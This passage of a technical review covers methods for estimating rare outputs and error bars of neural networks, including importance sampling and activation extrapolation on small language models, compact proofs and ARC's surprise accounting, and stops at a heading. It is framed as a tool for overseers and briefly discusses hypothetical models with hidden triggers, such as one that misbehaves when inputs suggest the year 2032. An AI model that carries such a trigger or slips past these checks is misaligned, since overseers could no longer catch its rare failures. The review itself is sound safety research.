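They then adjusted the student's weights by gradient descent on this estimate for 256 steps. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, on 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar amount of computation. Training on the estimate worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training.

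Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the student's weights stop being random as training proceeds, so the method's guarantees no longer apply. The other is that sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, because the estimated loss is too high at some steps and too low at others. Covariance propagation makes the same error every time for the same weights, so its error doesn't cancel.

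This kind of error could be more serious when the loss is a rate of catastrophe, although the distillation test doesn't address that inference. Gradient descent favours weights with a low *estimate*. Some of those weights will have a low rate of catastrophe, and others will have a rate that the estimator understates. An error bar would give some warning if it widened as the weights moved away from those the estimator handles well.

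### An error bar for one network

Cumulant propagation returns one number for each output, with no error bar. The theorems bound its squared error only on average over random weights. Entrants in the contest had no reason to add an error bar, because AIcrowd scores only squared error and computation.

We can still describe the method in terms of probabilistic numerics, though none of these sources does. The distribution of the weights serves as the prior. Since the estimator has all the weights, the only uncertainty is about what it hasn't computed from them. In Oates and Sullivan's definition, the unknown object is the network, and the information operator returns the cumulants that the algorithm tracks. The posterior would then be the distribution of the average output among all random networks with the same tracked cumulants. Cumulant propagation gives something like the mean of this distribution,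 and a probabilistic version would also have to give its spread.

ARC has a similar notion of uncertainty. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer describes a subjective probability as the best guess about an empirical or logical fact by a smart gambler with limited computing power. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that such a gambler would consider uncorrelated. If the gambler could also estimate the size of each neglected term, adding their variances would give an error bar.

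We can already get a cruder error bar by generating 1,000 random networks of the same shape, comparing the estimate for each with a long sampling run, and finding the error that 95% of them stay below. An interval extending that far on either side of the estimate would contain the true average for about 95% of new random networks. We know exactly what population these networks come from and can draw from it as often as we like, which we couldn't do for the functions we wanted to integrate. Wu and colleagues have already measured 1,280 errors per setting at width 256, from five networks with 256 outputs each, but they report only the mean square.

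However, this interval would be equally wide for every network. A second-layer unit with two very large incoming weights and many tiny ones behaves like the two-input unit in our example, where the normal approximation was off by 17%. Random normal weights almost never produce such a unit in a wide network, so it hardly affects the average error, but anyone who saw one in a network's weights could tell that the estimate for that network was unreliable.

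Part of this error is predictable, and an estimator should correct that part instead of widening the interval. In our example, the first correction from the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the true value of 0.282. With 100 inputs of equal weight, the same correction removes almost all of the error. A good error bar for a particular network would cover the error left after the corrections we can compute, and it would be wider for the unit with two large weights.

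Error bars would also help detect when a network isn't typical of the prior. Winer applies the no-coincidence principle to any network whose behaviour is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, so we need to know the standard deviation to use this test. Suppose the estimate is usually within 0.001 of the true average for random networks, and the output of the network we are testing has a standard deviation of 1. If 10,000 runs give an average that differs from the estimate by 0.05, the gap is five standard errors of the sample and 50 times the estimator's usual error. We could then conclude that the weights are not a typical random draw. Agreement with the estimate would be much weaker evidence that the weights are typical, because a network can have an ordinary average and still behave unusually on one input in a billion.

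We should expect such gaps in trained networks. As the Alignment Research Center notes, particular higher-order cumulants can matter much more after training, so an interval calibrated on random networks can't be assumed to cover a trained network's average output.

### Averaging over weights instead of inputs

Random weights also define a prior over functions in the usual sense. If we fix a few inputs and draw the weights at random, the outputs at those inputs approach a joint normal distribution as the hidden layers get wider. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the depth and the activation function. Radford Neal described this limit in the 1990s, and many papers have built on it since.

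Wu and colleagues stress that this literature answers a different question. It fixes the input and asks how the output varies over random weights, whereas they fix the weights and average over random inputs. (Physicists call an average for one fixed set of weights quenched, and an average over the weights annealed.)

In a random network with one hidden layer, the final weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average output over both weights and inputs is zero. The average output over inputs alone varies from one wide network to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The Gaussian process therefore predicts 0 ± 0.8 for every network. But an overseer wants to know the average for a particular network, which might be 1.1 or −0.3, and the formula for one hidden layer gives it exactly from the weights.

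We can still use the Gaussian process prior to learn about one network by running it on some inputs and conditioning on the outputs. This is Bayesian quadrature, and it uses only the distribution the network's weights were drawn from, not their values. Some contest entrants used this prior to judge where to place their sample points. jamesrahenry's survey describes an entry that ran the 32-layer networks on a highly symmetric set of 66,048 points in 256 dimensions. Under the infinite-width prior, its expected error was 33% lower than that of the same number of random points taken in opposite pairs. The entrant also proved that no other fixed set of that many points, with nonnegative weights on the points, could improve on this by more than a few hundredths of a percent, so under this prior, choosing the positions well reduces the error by only about a third.

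The prior also predicts the size of the error. For this set of points, it predicted a mean squared error of 2.43 × 10⁻⁷, and the entry scored 2.09 × 10⁻⁷ on the public test networks, about 14% lower. The match is good partly because the organisers drew the networks at random, which makes the Gaussian process nearly the correct prior. Either the networks' finite width or the shortcuts the entry took could account for the gap.

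This check covers only the average error over many networks. With a fixed kernel, the predicted error is the same for every network, but the actual errors varied a lot. In another entrant's tests, rotating the whole set of points changed the squared error for a single network by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4.

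## Rare outputs of small language models

A trained language model's weights have structure that a random network lacks, and an estimator that uses this structure can do much better. In ARC's toy example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, about three million samples were enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

In a 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC imagines a model that behaves well until its inputs suggest that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect a mistake in them, such as the wrong president. Hilton would instead randomize the details that testers can't get right, so that a few of the newspapers are convincing by luck. If three neurons are each active when a particular detail is right, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an estimator with access to the neurons could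 assign a probability to the misbehaviour before anyone finds a convincing newspaper.

The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ can be far too low if the conditions have a common cause. Suppose one input in a billion meets all three, perhaps because it is a real newspaper from 2032. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻⁹, a billion times the structural estimate. The three million samples would almost certainly not reveal this, because the common cause raises the rate of each condition by at most a thousandth, and measuring a one-in-a-million rate that precisely takes about a trillion samples. But among inputs that meet the first condition, about one in a thousand meets all three, so a few thousand such inputs would reveal the problem if we could generate them.

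Correlations this strong also occur in real calculations. Gabriel Wu's 2025 Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. There are 9!⁹ ways to fill the nine 3×3 boxes so that each box contains every digit. In a random filling of this kind, any given row or column has a 0.28% chance of being correct, and treating all 18 as independent gives about 15,000 valid grids. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Much of the error comes from counting redundant constraints. If three boxes side by side are correct, and so are two of the rows that cross them, the third row must be correct too. The same holds for columns, so six of the 18 constraints are redundant. Dropping them raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹, still over 200 times too low.

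### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied low probability estimation in models small enough to check the estimates by brute force. They used three transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every one of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, which makes the model deterministic. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model output a particular token, such as "tree".

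The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, Python code that ends in a colon, capital letters after "He screamed:", English words and Spanish words. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long. Apart from a few fixed tokens, each token was drawn independently at random, so the English inputs were strings of unrelated words.

Running each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution showed how often each token was the model's top output. For each model and distribution, the targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all such tokens in the two cases with fewer than 256. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few to see most targets even once. The counts from the full runs are also noisy for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times, which gives a relative standard error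 of 48%, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero when q = p and depends only on their ratio. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other targets from the same distribution, which requires knowing the true probabilities of those targets.

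### Searching for inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution D′, under which the target is common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target t and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when three particular positions all hold "oak", and each independently does so with probability 1/1,000. The probability of "tree" is then 10⁻⁹. If D′ puts "oak" in each of these positions half the time, one draw in eight produces "tree". Each such draw gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the other draws count as zero, so the expected average is 10⁻⁹. With a thousand draws, the estimate is typically within about 8% of the true value.

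Suppose the model also outputs "tree" in response to an unrelated pattern involving "elm", which occurs in one input in ten million. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁷. A thousand draws from D′ would almost certainly miss the pattern and give the same estimate as before, 10⁻⁹ with an error bar of 8%, even though that estimate is now a hundred times too low. The method is still unbiased, because a draw with the "elm" pattern can have a weight about a billion times larger than usual.

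Wu and Hilton built D′ in two ways. Their first method, ITGIS, starts by drawing a batch of inputs from the original distribution. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, makes the helpful tokens more likely, and draws another batch. After 256 batches, it averages their weighted results. Because it adjusts each position separately, ITGIS can't learn that the target appears when, say, the last two tokens are the same.

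The other method, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to make a random walk visit points at chosen frequencies. MHIS makes each input's frequency proportional to its original probability times an exponential function of the target's logit. After a warm-up period, it weights the inputs it visits to estimate the target's probability.

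### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation needs no example of the target output. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the target's probability. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It treats this gap as normally distributed and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less.

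According to Hilton, the bulk of the logits' distribution was a poor guide to its tails when the team modelled it as normal. They therefore developed Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 inputs and record the 512 activations from which it calculates the logits.
2. Change coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
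3. Find the point nearest the mean at which the model would output the target, and take the direction from the mean to that point.
4. Split each recorded activation vector into a part **a** along this direction and a remainder **b**.
5. Combine every **a** with every **b**, including those from different inputs, and find the share of combinations that produce the target.

The last step combines 65,000 real activation vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and sorting makes it unnecessary to check each one. If **a** and **b** are independent and contribute equally to the target, about 1/√p samples are enough, which is about 30,000 when p is 10⁻⁹. If only one of them matters, QLD has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

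QLD presumes that **a** and **b** are independent, but the change of coordinates only makes them uncorrelated. For example, some inputs might raise the target's logit but raise a competing token's logit even more. Combining **a** from such an input with **b** from another could keep the target's high logit without the competing token's higher one, so that the target has the highest logit far more often than it does in reality.

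### Importance sampling wins, after a correction

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions. The figure in brackets is a typical factor of error, calculated from Wu and Hilton's results for squared error in the logarithm. They used a separate fit for those results.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 (13×) | 2.59 (14×) | 2.62 (14×) |
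| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 (11×) | 2.50 (12×) | 2.48 (12×) |
| QLD | 1.70 (7×) | 2.09 (9×) | 2.16 (9×) |
| ITGIS | 1.37 (4×) | 1.70 (6×) | 1.92 (7×) |
| MHIS | 1.55 (6×) | 1.65 (6×) | 1.48 (5×) |

The best constant guess replaces ordinary sampling as the baseline, because ordinary sampling would nearly always return zero. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model depth. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer one, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in deeper models.

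Importance sampling runs the real model on real inputs, so it includes any dependence between activations. QLD's error comes largely from its assumption that they are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell at first but levelled off above importance sampling's. The test also suited importance sampling, because gradients often led to inputs that produced the target, and independent tokens made the importance weights easy to calculate.

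Importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse in practice. Importance sampling therefore estimates the probability of a given hash as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model could use the same kind of function to recognize a secret trigger.

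This limit also affects training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is essentially ordinary adversarial training. Lowering an extrapolated estimate could in principle remove failures no one has triggered, which is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even though it performed worse.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without the fitted correction, using a family of losses that stay finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate. The ranking reversed. With a loss that treats over- and underestimates about equally, ITGIS scored 707, MHIS 380, and QLD 47 on the four-layer model. The importance sampling methods did badly because they often found no triggering input and returned zero.

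The two rankings measure different things. Wu and Hilton's correction helps methods whose estimates are informative but on the wrong scale, and it turns a zero into a reasonable guess. To apply such a correction, an overseer would need a set of events that resemble the catastrophe and have known probabilities. Without that set, the overseer has only the raw estimates, and a zero from a failed search is dangerous.

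QLD's raw estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and this bias helps under losses that penalize underestimates heavily. Some upward adjustment is also correct when we are unsure of a probability. Suppose that whenever a method returns v, the true probability is equally likely to be 10v or v/10. The estimate with the lowest expected Itakura–Saito loss is then the average of the two, 5.05v. If a method gave a distribution over the true probability, we could calculate this estimate directly instead of relying on a bias that happens to be in the right direction.

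### Is the fitted tail calibrated?

A distribution fitted to activations works as a prior, though none of these papers analyses it as probabilistic numerics would. Samples can check the distribution only over the range they cover, and the target lies outside that range. For example, a model might output the target when some internal quantity is at least six standard deviations above its mean. With 65,000 samples, we can check the quantity's distribution out to about 4.2 standard deviations. If it looks normal up to that point and stays normal beyond it, the target's probability is one in a billion. If it instead follows a power law beyond that point, joining the normal curve smoothly, the probability is about 20 times higher. If a separate mechanism produces the target on one input in a million, the probability is 1,000 times higher, and 94% of sets of 65,000 samples would contain no sign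 of the mechanism.

Parulekar and Liu tested the effect of the tail directly. Their estimator, GA-AMLS, assumes that each activation, after the change of coordinates, independently follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and ranks them by how close the target is to having the highest logit. It keeps the top 40%, copies them to restore the number to 2,000, and moves the copies randomly, consistently with the assumed distribution. It repeats this until the target has the highest logit, then multiplies the surviving fractions together to estimate the probability. Keeping 40% each round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

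On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, the heaviness of the tails affected how many of 12 targets got an estimate at least 1,000 times too low. Eleven did with the tails of a normal distribution, one did with the default Student-t tails, and none did with still heavier tails. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions. Letting the activations have large values together, instead of independently, also removed the remaining failures on hexadecimal inputs. An overseer couldn't make these comparisons for a real catastrophe, because they require knowing the true probabilities.

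Error bars based on repeated runs of GA-AMLS would be far too narrow. When Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on the same target, the results typically varied by a factor of about 1.3 or less. The errors from one target to another typically ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the model and inputs. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale.

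We could get a better interval from the method's errors on other targets, as we could from simulation for random networks. MHIS on the four-layer model is typically off by a factor of 5 after the correction. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval has to extend a factor of about 27 in each direction. This interval would be calibrated on average over tokens picked at random from the same range of probabilities and the same inputs. It might not be calibrated for a catastrophic output, which we wouldn't pick at random from a vocabulary. Measuring the errors also requires the true probabilities, which took billions of runs to find for this small model.

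### Deduction-projection estimators

QLD uses only the activations just before the output. Gabriel Wu's thesis describes a broader class of methods, called deduction-projection estimators, that can follow a distribution through the whole network. At each layer, a deduction step calculates exactly how the layer changes the current distribution. The result is usually too complicated to keep, so a projection step replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family, which is the only source of error in the final answer.

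Covariance propagation, for example, uses the joint normal distributions as its simple family. The closest member of that family, by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), has the same means and covariances as the distribution being approximated. Other families, such as mixtures of normals, would give other estimators. The choice of family serves the same purpose as a heuristic argument did for ARC's universal estimator.

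Gabriel Wu illustrates the advantage of deductive calculation over sampling with a network that subtracts 10 from a standard normal input and applies a ReLU. The output is positive with a probability of about 10⁻²³, so no feasible sample would distinguish the network from one that always returns zero, but a deductive calculation can.

Projection can also discard the information needed to estimate a rare output. In the same network, the output exceeds 1 when the input exceeds 11, and we can calculate from the input distribution that this has a probability of exactly 2 × 10⁻²⁸. If we first project the output onto a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. An output of 1 is then more than two trillion standard deviations from the mean, and the estimated probability is effectively zero, because the projection preserves the mean and variance exactly but loses the tail. To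 estimate the probability of a rare failure, we would have to choose a family of distributions that preserves the region where the failure happens.

The thesis counts activation extrapolation as a simplified form of these estimators, so its language-model results are those of Wu and Hilton. The thesis reports a clearer success in training small recurrent networks on an algorithmic task. A network's accuracy changes only in jumps as its weights change, so the gradient of a sampled accuracy is almost always zero. Training on a deduction-projection estimate of accuracy often produced more accurate networks than training on cross-entropy, the usual substitute for accuracy.

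### Larger models

Parulekar and Liu used the same one- to four-layer models, so they did not test whether activation extrapolation works at larger scales. Work on larger models has relied on sampling, and most of it estimates a different quantity, how often a model's randomly drawn answer to a fixed prompt is harmful.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. They also used importance sampling, drawing answers from altered copies of each model that were more likely to answer harmfully. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and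 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with 10,000 samples. An estimate that low depends on the altered copy producing every important kind of harmful answer that the original can produce, as in the "elm" example.

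*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also deals with complete answers, but separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they look like. Angell and colleagues say its experiments mainly concern the readability of stories from a small model.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a model's internals only to decide where to sample. The model generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the method can group the unfinished ones, at first by the model's activations and later by a harmfulness score. The method copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, though misleading activations can waste samples.

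On a toxic-story task with a 33-million-parameter model, the best groupings were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random groups were less efficient. For one grouping, the average over 40 runs came within 1% of the reference probability, but this was partly luck, since the standard error of that average was about 26%. The reference probability, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, rests on only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples.

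Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the definition of a failure after sampling, by lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the old samples. The true probability rose to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Two importance sampling methods, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the original, more toxic stories. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the true probability. An overseer who isn't sure in advance what a catastrophe will look like has a similar problem, since samples aimed at one kind of failure can miss another.

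## Trained networks: proofs, explanations and the choice of prior

Training changes a network so much that the distribution its initial weights were drawn from becomes a very poor prior. For example, a small transformer can be trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. With random weights, it is right one time in 64 on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Intervals calibrated on random networks would miss these accuracies by a wide margin.

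Simple selection is enough to cause errors of this kind. If we generate a million random networks and keep the one with the highest average output, its average will typically be 4.9 standard deviations above the mean across networks. Gradient descent searches far more effectively than this.

Estimators built for random networks fail on trained ones for a related reason. Training can make some of the higher-order cumulants that they leave out large. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give the estimator advice about which of these cumulants to track, and to update the advice after every training step. The advice might be a more structured distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. For calibration, that distribution would be a population the network plausibly belongs to. ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated, because the weights themselves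 may not have a short description, even if something the network computes from them does.

For small networks, our prior could be the population of networks that the same training procedure produces from other random seeds. The 151 accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, so we could predict the next network's accuracy quite well before running it. But an overseer can't train 151 copies of a frontier model, and sampling wouldn't reveal the rate of a very rare failure in any of them.

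### Proving a limit for one network

A proof about a particular network does not require a population of networks. Gross and colleagues chose a task with only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so that they could compare the accuracy bound from each proof with the network's exact accuracy.

They began by working out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer's attention head sets how much weight each input token gets. In these networks, it gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies what it attended to into the output.

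Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that the result can't exceed the network's true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof runs the network on every input. A much shorter one, called the cubic proof because its number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only simplified inputs, which contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on every simplified version of an input is also right on the original input.

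Sub-cubic proofs are even shorter. They replace some of the network's matrices with simpler approximations and assume that the approximation errors have the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Limit on the failure rate | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 0.08% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 4.7% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 30% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without one of its tricks | 34.9% | 65% | 2 million |

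On average over the 151 networks, the cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, but its upper bound on the failure rate is about 60 times the true rate.

The trick in the last row shows how understanding a network helps us prove tighter bounds. Suppose a network adds y to −y, where y is between −1 and 1. The sum is always zero, but a proof that bounds the two parts separately can only show that it is at least −2. If we know that both parts depend mainly on the same y, we can combine them before looking for the worst case. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of which parts of their networks varied with which inputs to double the accuracy they could prove, with about the same amount of computation.

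The researchers built 102 proof strategies. Among proofs that used the same approximation, the limits were tighter for networks that the approximation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source. It measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the limit and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting limit useless. As a rough illustration, suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors of the same size. The total is 10,000 times one error if they all have the same sign, but typically only 100 times one error if their signs are unrelated. A proof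 has to allow for the larger total unless someone proves that the errors don't line up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why they don't. They suggest giving up the worst case and using heuristic arguments like those of Christiano, Neyman and Xu, which would presume that the errors are unrelated.

That would also give up the guarantee. Ordinary sampling with ten thousand random inputs would find about eight failures, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.14% on the failure rate. The cubic proof's limit is more than 30 times higher, but it is certain, and it holds for this particular network whatever prior we started with.

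A proved limit is very crude as a probability distribution. It rules out failure rates above 4.7% but doesn't distinguish between the rates below that. We can combine it with a prior by removing everything in the prior above 4.7%, but this changes little if we already thought such a high rate unlikely. A proof that a catastrophe happens on at most one input in a million would have to account for all but a millionth of the inputs.

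### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for estimates rather than proofs. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny networks to practise on, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance. ARC grades these estimates by comparing their accuracy with that of sampling for the same amount of computation, and by surprise accounting, which measures how much of the network's performance remains a coincidence.

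An event has n bits of surprise if it is as unlikely as n fair coin tosses all coming up heads. The earlier circuit, with 20 input bits and five output bits, never outputs five zeros. If we treat the circuit as a random function, this has about 48,000 bits of surprise. If we then discover that its final output bit depends on only three inputs and equals 1 in all eight cases, the total falls to 8 bits for the eight 1s, plus some bits for whatever we had to check to find that only three inputs matter. Nothing else needs explaining, because an output whose final bit is 1 can't be five zeros.

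An explanation's total surprise is the surprise of the facts it relies on plus any surprise left in the result. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no more than the bits of optimization used to select it. For example, choosing the best of a million random networks takes about 20 bits of optimization, so we should expect that network to show a coincidence of about 20 bits.

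ARC discusses networks that find the second-largest number in a list. The simplest reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller. It is a recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and updates its hidden units after each. With ideal weights, its two hidden units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second. Only one of the final values can be positive, the first if x₀ is smaller and the second if x₁ is.

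The trained version has 10 parameters and comes very close to this ideal. ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the comparison always gives the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong in two thin wedges next to the line x₀ = x₁. Together, the wedges cover about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all directions, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

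The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the rough sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four regions that are always right;
- 22 bits for the near equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to make those pairs of numbers nearly equal.

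Checking every region won't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most surprise that optimization could account for.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of a network ARC built by hand | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
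| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more hidden units | Partial |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC identified what five of the 16 hidden units do. One holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others hold similar maximums that exclude a different position. Most of the remaining 11 units have denser connections, and ARC had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations. ARC therefore could not adequately estimate the network's accuracy from its partial understanding. Ten thousand test runs would measure that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC says that a mechanistic method that matched sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

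Outside readers have since explained more of how this network works, partly by fitting simple formulas to its activations. Under ARC's rules, such a formula can't support a mechanistic estimate until someone derives the formula from the weights.

ARC's challenge also shows how we could test error bars for trained networks. To judge a method, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different seeds would be better but would take more computation. With either set of networks, we could check how often a stated interval contains the true accuracy, though ARC proposes measuring only the squared error.

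Surprise accounting could reward good error bars, because ARC measures the surprise that remains after allowing for the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose an estimator gives 95.0% ± 0.1% and the true accuracy is 95.3%. A miss that large has a probability of about one in 370, so it adds more than 8 bits. If the stated error were ±0.5%, the same miss would add less than one bit.

### Simplicity as a prior

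If no explanation is available, an overseer could instead start from what trained networks tend to have in common. One candidate is a prior that favours simple functions. Random weights already favour simple functions to some extent. For example, suppose a single unit reads seven bits and outputs 1 if a weighted sum of them is positive, with each weight equally likely to be positive or negative. The unit outputs 0 on all 128 inputs whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens with probability 1/128. If every function from seven bits to one were equally likely, this probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸.

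How much we can learn from tests depends heavily on the prior. Suppose we try the seven inputs that have exactly one bit set to 1, and get 0 each time. For the single unit, this shows that all the weights are negative, so we know the output on all 128 inputs. If every function is equally likely, we learn nothing about the other 121 inputs from the same results. A network with one more unit could also output 0 on all seven tests and still output 1 when every bit is set.

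How strongly random weights favour simple functions depends on the activation function. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when the outputs of a wide random network on different inputs become nearly independent. If σ is the activation function and k is the correlation between a unit's values on two inputs, the correlation one layer later is approximately

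$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal with correlation k. This holds when the weights are scaled to keep the variance constant from layer to layer.

For ReLU, applying this formula repeatedly raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.81 after five layers and 0.90 after ten. Deep random ReLU networks therefore give similar outputs on different inputs. If we subtract 0.399 from ReLU, so that its average over a standard normal input is zero, the correlation instead falls to 0.18 after five layers and 0.05 after ten. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation falls to zero if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. Tanh also meets both conditions. A hundred identical outputs are good evidence about the next one under a random ReLU prior, but almost none under a deep random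 tanh prior.

A prior over random networks becomes more relevant to trained ones if we condition it on the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and co-authors compared this conditioned prior with the functions gradient descent finds. They trained networks many times on the same data and recorded how often training produced each function, identifying functions by their outputs on a finite test set. They then used Gaussian processes to estimate how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across several architectures and datasets, and both favoured simple functions with low error.

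This supports using a Gaussian process conditioned on the training data as a first approximation to a trained network. But the match wasn't exact, and the differences depended on training settings such as the batch size and the optimizer. Agreement on a test set provides little evidence about inputs unlike any in it. An overseer worried about rare failures needs to know how much probability the prior gives to functions that behave normally on every test but differently elsewhere.

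A simplicity prior can give these functions more probability than one might expect. As an illustration not taken from these papers, suppose a function's probability halves for every extra bit in its shortest description. Compared with a model that has 100-bit inputs and never fails, a model that fails on exactly one input takes 100 more bits to specify that input, plus perhaps 10 to mark it as an exception. Each such model is therefore 2¹¹⁰ times less probable than the one that never fails. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so together they are only about a thousand times less probable, and a billion clean tests would hardly change that. Models whose failures have a trigger with a short description, such as a particular year, are individually much more probable.

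### Networks selected to look safe

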